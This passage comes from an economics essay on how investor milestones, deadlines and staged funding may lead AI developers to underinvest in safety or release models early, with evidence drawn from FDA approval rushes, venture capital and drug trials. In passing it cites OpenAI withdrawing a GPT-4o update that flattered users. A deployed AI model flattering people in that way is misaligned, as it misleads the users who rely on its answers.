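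The provider may still invest too little in safety, because it pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, and each client then keeps part of the benefit. If the provider has half the bargaining power, it pays the whole cost but receives only half the gain. The clients as a group would pay for more safety, but each negotiates separately, so they do not arrange to do so.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose 100 training examples from the provider protect a client as well as 10 of the client's own, because the provider's data is less specific to the client's business. Suppose also that clients do some safety training of their own and pay a fixed fee on top of the cost of running the model. Tsoy's equations then imply that a provider with half the bargaining power invests a quarter of the amount in safety that would maximise the industry's total profit.

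Charging clients a mark-up on each unit of use makes the shortfall worse, because it raises their cost of producing more and they use the model less. With ten clients selling moderately similar products, the provider's investment falls to about a sixth of the best level for the industry. The case with per-use mark-ups fits Anthropic better, since its revenue comes mostly from businesses that pay according to use.

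Competition among the client firms is more favourable to safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also reduces the profits that would repay this spending, and total safety investment sometimes falls.

In the model, total safety investment never falls as the market grows, and it can rise because preventing accidents becomes more valuable when clients use the AI more. Growth in usage can therefore support spending to prevent ordinary errors.

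The result does not extend to harms that customers ignore. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become steadily less common with more training data. The main measure of economic welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, although an appendix considers it. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training does not make the AI less useful, so the model includes the cost of a safety budget but not the usage a developer loses by restricting what its AI will do.

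### Do business customers pay for safety?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a company that earns most of its revenue from businesses. A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions, for example, could lose money if the answers are wrong.

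Anthropic's commercial success is weak evidence that investing in safety helps revenue grow. The company received the Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade, a C+, and its revenue has grown very quickly. But customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, and fast-growing companies can afford larger safety teams. Separating these explanations would require data on how customers choose between equally capable, equally priced models that differ in safety.

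Businesses also care about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40 percent of respondents said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Customers trying to cut their bills may be less willing to pay extra for a safer model, particularly if they cannot measure the difference in safety.

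Some customers want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Safety and sales are likely to conflict in cases like this one, where the limits would mostly protect people other than the customer.

Investment analysts treat safety as both an attraction and a possible cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit revenue from the most capable models. Anthropic mentions its commitment to safety on the cover of its S-1, but Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business.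 If he is right, Anthropic's managers expected investors to welcome safety more as a selling point than as an expense.

### What developers spend on safety

Testing any of this would require each developer's safety budget over several years and the dates and terms of its funding. The public figures are much too incomplete for this. Even the Future of Life Institute's index, which combines public documents with a survey of the companies, does not measure spending in any of its 37 indicators.

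Staff numbers are one substitute for spending figures. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. From a rough estimate of staffing, she concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models. The comparison suggests a large imbalance, but a count by job title leaves out engineers who do safety work within product teams. It also leaves out computing power, which may cost more than the staff.

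Publications are another substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge from titles whether research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was safety work. It cautions against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers and theirs come from posts on company websites. A count of titles also gives a short post the same weight as a project that took a year and thousands of processors.

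The largest published sum comes from a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", a category that includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion of this within a year. Even if that $1 billion all went to AI resilience, it would equal only about 4 percent of OpenAI's annualized first-quarter revenue. OpenAI budgeted a much smaller sum, $2 million, for outside research on AI and mental health. It received more than 1,000 applications, so the budget amounted to less than $2,000 per application.

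The foundation's money is separate from the company's operating budget. A usage target could therefore lead OpenAI to move its own researchers from safety to products while the foundation's published commitment stayed at $25 billion.

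## How a funding milestone changes release dates

An AI developer can reduce its safety investment without cutting its safety budget by releasing a model before testing is finished. A funding milestone with a deadline gives the developer a reason to do this if it could lose the payment by delaying the release. Evidence from venture capital and drug regulation suggests that deadlines affect when people act. Researchers disagree about whether rushing to meet them makes products less safe.

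### What a month of testing is worth

Delaying a release improves safety only if the developer might find a flaw during the delay and fixing it before release would prevent harm that a later fix would not.

The value of delaying a release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model afterward. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so it has more to gain from finding flaws before release.

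Suppose a model is ready to launch, and another month of testing has a 5 percent chance of catching a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm. The developer would bear $2 billion of this through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. On average, the extra testing is worth 0.05 × 2 = $0.1 billion to the developer and 0.05 × 10 = $0.5 billion to society as a whole. If the delay costs $0.05 billion in lost sales, the developer does better by waiting.

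Further months of testing usually find less. If the chance of catching a flaw falls by 60 percent each month, the second month is worth $0.04 billion to the developer and $0.2 billion to society. The developer would therefore wait one month, while society would benefit from three. Even with no funding milestone, the developer releases too early because most of the harm would fall on others. (This treats lost sales as the whole cost of delay. If users would also lose something by waiting, the best delay for society is shorter.)

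### How a payment date changes the decision

Now suppose an investor will pay the developer $10 billion if usage reaches a target by a set date. A month's delay makes the developer 5 percentage points more likely to miss the target. If it missed, it could raise the money elsewhere, but the worse terms would cost it $2 billion. This adds 0.05 × $2 billion = $0.1 billion to the expected cost of waiting, bringing it to $0.15 billion. The month of testing is still worth only $0.1 billion to the developer, so it releases the model immediately.

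The developer gains $0.05 billion by skipping the test, and society loses about $0.45 billion. The extra funding cost does not count as a loss to society here because it transfers value from the existing owners to the new investors.

In this example, the developer delays release for a month of testing if the delay raises the chance of missing the target, and so losing the payment, by less than 2.5 percentage points. The table compares several funding terms, assuming in every case that the month of testing is worth $0.1 billion to the developer.

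| Funding terms | Effect of a month's delay | Cost to the developer | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No milestone | Lost sales only | $0.05 billion | Waits |
| Milestone with a close date | 5 points more likely to miss $10 billion | $0.15 billion | Releases |
| Milestone with a longer window | 1 point more likely to miss $10 billion | $0.07 billion | Waits |
| Milestone with no date, ample cash | Payment arrives a month later | About $0.05 billion | Waits |
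| Milestone with no date, little cash | Borrows $2 billion for a month at 12 percent a year | $0.07 billion | Waits |

If the milestone has no deadline, delaying a release postpones the payment without forfeiting it. The developer can then restore the month of testing, unless it would run out of cash and could not borrow. A later deadline is less dependable because, if the investor demands a higher target in return for the extra time, the developer may be just as close to missing it in the final month. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which row describes them.

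A developer preparing for a new funding round has more freedom than one with a dated milestone. If it has enough cash, it can postpone the round until the tested model has been on sale for a few months.

### Listings timed to suit investors

Venture firms raise money for one fund at a time, and a new firm has few past successes to show potential investors. Gompers (1996) argued in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry* that young venture firms therefore take companies public earlier, to build a reputation and raise their next fund. In his sample of 433 stock-market listings, companies backed by young venture firms were younger when they listed than those backed by established firms. The young venture firms had also spent less time on the companies' boards.

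Gompers found that shares in these early listings were more underpriced, meaning the company sold them for less than buyers in the market would soon pay. Underpricing, usually measured by how much the share price rises on the first day of trading, hurts the existing owners.

Young venture firms held smaller stakes, so they bore less of this cost. Suppose an early listing costs a company's owners $10 million. A venture firm with a 10 percent stake loses $1 million, which it may accept if the listing helps it raise a new fund. The other owners lose $9 million and get nothing from the new fund. As in the AI example, whoever influences the date bears only part of the loss from acting early.

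Hibara and Mathew (2004), in *Grandstanding and Venture Capital Firms in Newly Established IPO Markets*, found the same age difference in Japan, where two stock markets for smaller and younger companies opened in 1999 and 2000. Besides reputation, another possible explanation is that venture firms can handle only a limited number of companies at once and list some early to make room for others (Pinheiro, *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, 2008). Under either explanation, the listing date depends partly on the investor's situation, not only on whether the company is ready.

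A listing is a financial event, and none of this research measured product safety. Gompers's explanation would apply mainly to a small AI developer whose lead investor is a new venture fund. Amazon and Google do not have to impress fund investors, so they lack this reason to hurry.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulation provides evidence on safety itself. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the FDA has to review 90 percent of new drugs by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff, much as a developer risks losing a tranche of funding.

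The FDA's review deadlines affected when it approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) examined 1,034 drugs the agency approved between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, the approval rate among those still awaiting a decision was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it, which suggests that changing a deadline may only change when the rush happens.

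It is harder to establish whether these late approvals were less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that they were less safe, but Carpenter later admitted mistakes in the data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*, his corrected data had severe safety problems emerging for 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

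The FDA published its own counts for the same numbers of drugs. It had withdrawn 5.7 percent of the near-deadline drugs for safety reasons, compared with 2.7 percent of the others. It had added new boxed warnings, its most prominent safety warnings, to 11.4 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 8.4 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 11 drugs had been withdrawn, five of them near-deadline approvals. If the FDA had approved two of those five at another time, both withdrawal rates would have been 3.5 percent.

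Together, the FDA's two lists show a withdrawal or a new boxed warning for 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs, or 15 percent, which matches Carpenter's figure. They show the same for 23 of the other drugs, or 10 percent, which is twice the share Carpenter reported. The dispute therefore seems to be mainly about how many of the other drugs had problems.

Carpenter and colleagues then analysed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease each drug treated and several other factors. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The FDA's unadjusted counts imply a ratio of only about 2.2 for withdrawals. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the new data also contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After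 they corrected for both, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

Two later papers also reached different results. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors...*, studied 219 drugs using the FDA's internal records and found no link between the timing of approval and serious problems.

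Downing and colleagues counted safety communications, which Schick, Miller and colleagues left out. These made up nearly half of the 123 events in Downing and colleagues' data, and only three events were withdrawals. Approval near a deadline may therefore lead to more safety warnings later without making the FDA more likely to approve a drug it should have rejected. That would fit a mechanism that Carpenter and colleagues suggest. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels, which explain how to use a drug safely, at the end of a review. An AI developer short of time might similarly be right to release a model but set its usage limits badly.

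Alternatively, reviewers may finish easy cases early, leaving more of the difficult drugs until the deadline. Downing and colleagues found fewer than half as many safety events, other things equal, among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because the evidence for those drugs was clear.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals around dates that carry no formal penalty. Regulators in the United States, Europe and three Asian countries granted 18.6 percent of approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more reported side effects, including deaths, although they did not appear to be more novel or complex. In years when regulators had approved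 few drugs before December, they approved especially many that month, and those drugs had even more reported side effects.

This evidence supports the view that hurry can reduce safety, and suggests that people can hurry even when no money depends on it. An AI developer with no payment at risk might still rush to launch a model by the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the hurry caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not say whether it did more harm than good because they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner.

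Faster work does not have to be less safe. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes research on an FDA programme in which senior regulators help companies plan trials of promising drugs. The programme shortened late-stage development by 23 percent through better planning, and the drugs were as safe after approval as similar ones that took the normal route. An AI developer that automates its safety tests could likewise release a model earlier without testing it less.

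According to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, later rules added two months to both of the FDA's deadlines for reviewing new drugs and let the agency extend a review by three months when a company submits major new information. A similar extension in a funding contract would help a developer that had already found a serious flaw, but not one deciding whether to spend another month looking for flaws.

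### When funding makes no difference to the date

A milestone changes the release date only if the developer would otherwise have waited. Suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model, which raises the sales lost from a month's delay from $50 million to $120 million. Testing is worth $100 million to the developer, so it releases immediately with or without a milestone. In practice, the effects of competition and milestones are hard to separate, because losing customers to a competitor also makes a usage target harder to reach.

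A later funding round can give the developer a reason to delay release. If the flaw in the example caused a public accident, investors might offer worse terms in that round, costing the developer another $2 billion if it were raising $10 billion. Avoiding a 5 percent chance of this is worth $0.1 billion, which raises the value of the month of testing to $0.2 billion. That is more than the $0.15 billion cost of waiting, so the developer tests the model despite the milestone.

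That works only if the accident happens before the next round and investors hear about it. Among the drugs Downing and colleagues followed, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. Some AI flaws become obvious within days, but others, such as a gradual effect on users' mental health, could take longer to notice than the months between funding rounds.

An early release can also improve safety if the developer limits it to a small share of users. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of containing the $10 billion flaw, and a month of internal testing would find it half the time. Releasing the model to 1 percent of users for that month instead might reveal the flaw 80 percent of the time, because users try things that testers do not. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the limited release would prevent about $0.79 billion of expected harm, compared with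 $0.5 billion for internal testing.

If a flaw lets a single malicious user cause the whole $10 billion of harm, a small release could be nearly as dangerous as a full one. The developer can reduce this risk by admitting only vetted users, but those users are less likely to reveal how a criminal would misuse the model. A limited release also adds little to measured usage, so a developer close to its target has a reason to open the model to everyone before the trial ends.

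## Does staged funding favour quick results?

Staged funding can also affect which projects a company pursues, because investors see results from some projects much sooner than from others. Research on cancer drugs and venture-backed start-ups suggests that private investors favour projects with early, cheap results. But the drug companies that most often moved weak products forward were small ones with plenty of cash, not those that needed the next payment. None of this research measured spending on AI safety, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

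### Weak drugs at companies with plenty of cash

Drug companies decide after each phase of human trials whether to pay for the next. Phase I usually tests a drug's safety on fewer than 30 people. Phase II also tests whether the drug works and involves up to a few hundred patients, while Phase III may involve thousands. One estimate for large drug companies put the average cost of a trial at $15 million in Phase I, $24 million in Phase II and $86 million in Phase III.

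In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with small ones, which had annual revenue of $30 million or less and often only one drug in development. The small companies moved 61 percent of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45 percent at established companies. But only 14 percent of the small companies' Phase II drugs went on to Phase III within three years, compared with 35 percent at established companies. Tumours shrank in about 6 percent of patients in the small companies' Phase II trials and 12 percent in the established companies' trials.

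The small companies with the most cash account for most of the difference:

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Moved to Phase II | Phase II drugs that moved to Phase III | Phase I drugs that reached Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 45% | 35% | 16% |
| Small, under $30 million in cash | 55 | 51% | 25% | 13% |
| Small, more cash | 41 | 76% | 3% | 2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers with only one drug lose their jobs, or much of the value of their expertise, if they abandon it. Suppose a Phase II trial costs 24 and has a 12 percent chance of success, which would be worth 150. The trial is worth 18 on average, so shareholders lose 6 by paying for it. A manager who values staying in business at 9 still prefers to go ahead. If the company has 24 in cash, nobody can stop the manager. If it has only 2, it must raise 22 from outside investors for a trial worth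 18, and they will refuse.

Continuing weak drugs was probably expensive. If Phase II testing cost $23.5 million per drug, the cash-rich small companies spent about $730 million for every drug that reached Phase III, compared with about $94 million for small companies with less cash and $67 million for established ones. However, the $730 million estimate is based on only one success among 31 drugs. A second success would have halved it, though it would still have been almost four times the figure for small companies with less cash.

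Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for another explanation, that small companies continued more often because they were pursuing riskier drugs with larger rewards. The small companies' drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and adjusting for market size did not change the result. Drugs launched by small companies earned an average of $108 million in their third year on sale, compared with $204 million for those launched by established companies. But this comparison includes only seven drugs from small companies, and established companies may have sold more because they had larger sales forces.

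Experience may also help established companies run trials better. That could explain why their drugs did better in Phase II, but not why small companies with more cash did so much worse than those with less. Established companies may also drop promising drugs for commercial reasons. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, treats the decision to begin trials as depending on expected profits as well as technical promise. A company with 20 drugs and enough money to test ten will set a higher standard than a company with only one drug.

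The weakest part of the evidence is the comparison between companies with more and less cash, because companies did not receive cash at random. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that drug companies may raise more money when investors value the industry highly. Investors may be less careful at such times, so some cash-rich companies could have had worse drugs from the start.

The sample also leaves out 65 drugs from private companies, many of which probably had venture funding. Guedj and Scharfstein thought venture investors might refuse to pay for weak drugs, or might push a drug into a later phase to make the company easier to take public, as Gompers's work on young venture firms suggests. Payments from a large partner, usually an established drug company that funded development in return for the right to sell the drug, did not seem to make small companies more selective. Small companies with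 such a partner moved drugs to Phase II about as often as those without one.

The need for outside money seems to have made these companies more selective, possibly because outside investors could examine Phase I results before paying. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument about AI funding, that needing the next payment always makes a company rush.

### Suspiciously good results from smaller sponsors

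A company that needs good results to continue might also misreport its results. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for signs of this in 12,621 results from 4,977 Phase II and Phase III trials in a public American registry. Each result was a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug worked no better than the alternative. By convention, a p-value below 5 percent counts as statistically significant.

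Adda and colleagues did not find a cluster of p-values just below 5 percent, which would be expected if companies often adjusted their analyses until they just passed. But in Phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest, the number of results jumped at the 5 percent threshold and stayed high at lower p-values. This suggests that some of these companies withheld nonsignificant results. Less important measures from the same trials showed no meaningful jump.

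Among trials sponsored by companies, 46 percent of Phase II results and 71 percent of Phase III results were significant. A rise like this can happen without misconduct, because companies continue with their most promising drugs. Suppose 46 of 100 drugs have significant Phase II results, and a company continues 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It then takes about 38 drugs into Phase III. If each drug's result is the same as in Phase II, 72 percent of the Phase III results will be significant.

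Adda and colleagues matched Phase II trials to later Phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition to estimate how much of the rise this kind of selection could explain.

| Sponsor | Rise in significant results, Phase II to III | Part that selection does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest drug companies | 21.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 18.4 points |

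The 3.4 points for the largest companies could easily be due to chance. Smaller companies were less selective. They went on to a Phase III trial after about 34 percent of their Phase II results, compared with 25 percent at the ten largest, and were especially likely to continue after a weak result. This agrees with Guedj and Scharfstein's finding, although the data are more recent and cover many diseases.

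The estimate assumes that a drug will do as well in Phase III as a similar drug did in Phase II. If smaller companies learned from Phase II and chose better doses or more suitable patients, some of the unexplained 18.4 points would reflect better trials. Adda and colleagues also compared companies by size, not by how much cash they had or needed, and their smaller sponsors include every company outside the top ten. So the gap may have more to do with reputation than with funding, since a small company has less to lose if it is caught hiding results. The gap also fits Laux's expectation that founders manipulate more in biotechnology, where outsiders struggle to judge performance.

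### Why cancers that need long trials get less private research

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) provides the best evidence that private research favours quick results. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients would survive for years anyway. For example, of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a private company funded the one on patients with advanced cancer, which took 3 years, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the one on patients with early-stage cancer, which took 18 years.

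Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10 percent of whom survived five years. About 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, who had a five-year survival rate of about 70 percent. Across all the combinations, each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with about 9 percent fewer trials.

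This could simply mean that early cancers are harder to study or that there is less demand for treatments. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measure such as blood cell counts that stands in for survival. Companies can then finish a trial quickly even if patients live for many years. Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers with poor survival, where a surrogate saves little time, had about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival, so blood cancers are probably not just easier to research.

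Governments and charities may also prefer quick results, since patients benefit sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private and public trials. Where survival rates were 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. Nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and named a sponsor had public funding. The comparison's main weakness is that about half of all trials in the data did not name a sponsor. Budish and colleagues suspect that private sponsors were less likely to be named, but this would bias the result only if that difference varied with the survival rate.

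Patents could explain the extra fall in private trials without any short-termism. Companies usually patent a drug when they discover it, and the patent lasts 20 years. If there are no other delays, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2, so even a perfectly patient company would prefer the shorter trial.

Short-termism would instead make the company undervalue distant profits. Suppose it should require a return of 5 percent a year but requires 15 percent. It would then value a $100 million profit 3 years away at $66 million today instead of $86 million, and the same profit 18 years away at $8 million instead of $42 million.

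Budish and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation matters more, although the venture investors they interviewed informally stressed the effect of the fixed patent term. If patents explain the whole difference, this research is not evidence of how impatient investors affect a company. Testing this would require comparing drugs with equally long trials but different periods of protection. For example, a 2010 law gave some biological drugs 12 years of protection starting from FDA approval, however long their trials took. If companies still avoided long trials for these drugs, patents would be a less convincing explanation.

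### Investors who tolerate failure

Tian and Wang (2014) examined investors' patience more directly in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*. They studied companies that had venture funding before going public, and measured each investor's tolerance for failure by how long it had kept funding earlier companies that it eventually wrote off. An investor that typically funded failing companies for four years would count as more tolerant than one that stopped after two.

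Companies whose investors were more tolerant of failure were more innovative, as measured by their patents and the influence of those patents. The relationship was strongest for companies with a high risk of failure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, it was also much stronger when the investor joined at an early stage, and it lasted for several years after the company went public. Tian and Wang concluded that investors seem to shape a young company's culture.

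The researchers tested whether tolerant investors had merely chosen more innovative companies and found that this did not explain the result. A greater weakness is that the sample includes only companies that did well enough to go public, so it leaves out the money tolerant investors spend on companies that never recover. The measure of tolerance may also partly reflect investors' slowness to notice failure.

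Tolerance for failure can even reduce the number of risky companies that get any funding. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018) that an investor who promises to tolerate failure gives up the option to abandon a project. In the earlier example of a project with a 30 percent chance of success, giving up that option turned an expected gain of 17 into an expected loss of 4. An investor who never stopped funding early would have to turn that project down and fund a safer one.

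### Cheaper experiments and quicker abandonment

Ewens and colleagues used the arrival of cloud computing to study what happens when early experiments become cheaper. Until Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, a software start-up could spend millions of dollars before customers saw its product. The researchers examined first venture investments from 2002 to 2010. In the industries that benefited most from the cloud, the size of these investments fell by 20 percent. The total amount raised by companies that survived at least three years did not change, so investors were mainly saving money on the initial test.

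Investors used the savings to fund more start-ups with less supervision, an approach known as "spray and pray". They also abandoned more of the start-ups they funded. According to Ewens and colleagues, money shifted toward ideas that investors could test quickly and cheaply. The share of complex technologies fell because early experiments on them cost more and give investors less information.

Suppose a software project and a more complex project each have a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and need 20 to complete. An experiment on each project would show whether it will succeed. Before investors pay for the experiment, the option to continue is worth 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8 per project. If each experiment costs 9, investors fund neither project. If the cost falls to 3 for the software project but stays at 9 for the complex one, investors fund only the software project, and they abandon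 it after the experiment nine times out of ten.

In this example, the rise in abandonment doesn't harm start-ups, because nobody would have funded the software project before. The complex project is no worse off either. It would lose funding only if investors had a limited amount to spend and moved some of it to software. Ewens and colleagues found that the relative share of funding going to complex projects fell, but that share could fall whether or not investors moved money away from them.

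The comparison holds only if the cloud was the main change that affected these industries differently after 2006. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007 and created a new market for software, and the financial crisis followed a year later. Either could have changed which start-ups investors preferred.

### Why long projects are more likely to run out of money

A long project may fail simply because it has to raise money more often. Suppose a sound company has an 80 percent chance of finding investors each time it needs them. Its chance of completing its project is 64 percent if it needs two more rounds and 26 percent if it needs six.

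*Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) models staged funding. In the model, investors pay in stages because founders may hide failure, but the company must then find new investors before its cash runs out. A sale to a larger company can rescue the project, so long projects with few likely buyers are most at risk.

Parry used the funding histories of American start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 2005 and 2015 to estimate that 40 percent closed even though continuing would have been worthwhile, and that half of those would have been acquired or gone public with continued funding. The model also implies that software and internet companies would make up 53 percent of venture-backed start-ups without these problems, compared with the actual 61 percent. Science-based companies would gain most of the difference.

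These figures depend heavily on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a company that closed. The model's main version treats all start-ups as identical when they first receive funding. The estimates compare the real market with one in which investors can always find good companies and founders cannot hide failure. Investors could not reach that outcome just by paying everything upfront, because founders could then hide failure for longer.

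Parry also found the opposite problem, that funding can keep start-ups open too long. At any time, about 12 percent of start-ups with money left from their last round should have closed, while 23 percent of viable start-ups were looking for money. Investors who expect later funding to be scarce provide more at once, which protects sound companies but also lets failing ones continue.

More money for later rounds might help long projects. In Parry's simulation for the United Kingdom, moving 5 percent of all venture funding from early to late rounds raised the number of projects that grew into independent businesses by 15 percent. But investors initially funded fewer start-ups, and sales of companies that did not yet have a commercial product fell by 9 percent.

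Staging can therefore disadvantage long projects and still be better than the alternatives. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider it particularly valuable for new ventures because most fail. Stopping a weak project frees money and staff for others, and in drug development it also spares patients from volunteering for trials of drugs that are unlikely to work.

### Applying this to AI developers

Drug companies must complete the FDA's fixed sequence of safety trials before they can sell a drug, so a company that wants quick results has to choose a project with short trials. AI developers have no equivalent requirement, so they can get quick results from a project by shortening its safety tests or by increasing usage before finishing a long test.

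Investors also learn different things from early results in drug development and in AI. Tumour shrinkage is evidence about whether a cancer drug works, and a Phase I trial is evidence about whether it is safe, while usage of an AI model shows that people want it. Outside investors who refuse to fund unpopular models would impose the kind of discipline Guedj and Scharfstein observed, but they would select for demand rather than safety.

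Usage data also arrive much faster than evidence about rare harms. A developer can tell within days whether a new feature has raised usage by 5 percent. If a model has a flaw that appears in one conversation out of 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Automated tests can produce that many quickly, but simulated users may not trigger the flaw. Ewens and colleagues' evidence suggests that investors would prefer to pay for the feature rather than for testing to find the flaw.

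Research on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of later outcomes, suggests that a faster measure of safety could make staged funding favour quick results less. If a short test reliably predicted how much harm a model would cause after release, investors could reward long-term safety work without waiting years. Blood cell counts worked as a surrogate in blood cancers because they closely track survival. A safety score would not work this way if developers could raise it without reducing harm, because they could then inflate it.

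The patent explanation for Budish and colleagues' results does not apply directly to AI developers, who do not lose years of patent protection by testing for longer. But competition can also discourage long tests, even if every investor is patient. If a rival's better model will arrive in six months, a developer that spends two of those months on testing has only four in which to sell the most capable model.

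New safety methods may also be worth more to the industry than to the company that develops them. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later, while incremental candidates were easier to evaluate. If AI safety research is similar, a developer has reason to choose a small improvement over an unfamiliar method, because it can judge the improvement sooner and because competitors may get much of the benefit from the new method.

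Some of the venture research is less relevant to the largest AI developers because of their size. Tian and Wang's result was much weaker for investors who joined late, as Amazon and Google did with their 2026 investments in Anthropic. In Parry's account, long projects close when their company cannot raise another round, whereas Anthropic can pay for a five-year safety project from its existing cash. Anthropic's executives choose its research projects without investors approving each one, much as managers at an established drug company choose among many drugs. The risk Parry describes is more serious for a start-up whose only product is a new safety method.

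In other ways, Anthropic looks more like Guedj and Scharfstein's small drug companies with plenty of cash, because it is also well funded and depends on one family of products. Anthropic can abandon a flawed model and stay in business, whereas a company with only one drug often can't survive abandoning it. But if the evidence justified a long pause in selling all Claude models, Anthropic's managers would have much the same reason to continue as those companies' managers, and enough cash to do so without asking new investors.

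## Does financial pressure make products and workplaces less safe?

Workers get hurt more often at American companies that are short of money or close to missing an earnings forecast. The differences are modest, mostly below 15 percent, and researchers can only partly show that the financial pressure causes them. The closest precedent for the AI contracts is SoftBank's 2018 investment in the self-driving company Cruise. SoftBank held back $1.35 billion until Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. A Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian along a street, but SoftBank had sold its stake a year and a half earlier.

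### Injuries at companies short of money

Spending on safety takes years to pay off, so a company that needs cash now may cut it first. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested this with injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. The sample covered 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009, with an average of about four injuries a year per 100 employees.

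At workplaces that Cohn and Wardlaw could follow over time, injuries rose after the parent company took on more debt. A rise in debt of 22 percentage points as a share of the company's assets was followed by 5.6 percent more injuries the next year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably did not drive the borrowing. But changes in the company's cash made no visible difference to injuries within the same workplace. Companies also borrow for reasons that could make work more dangerous, such as expanding quickly with inexperienced staff, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat the debt result as strong evidence that borrowing causes injuries.

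They therefore examined three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons largely unrelated to safety. The percentages below are their estimates divided by the average injury rate.

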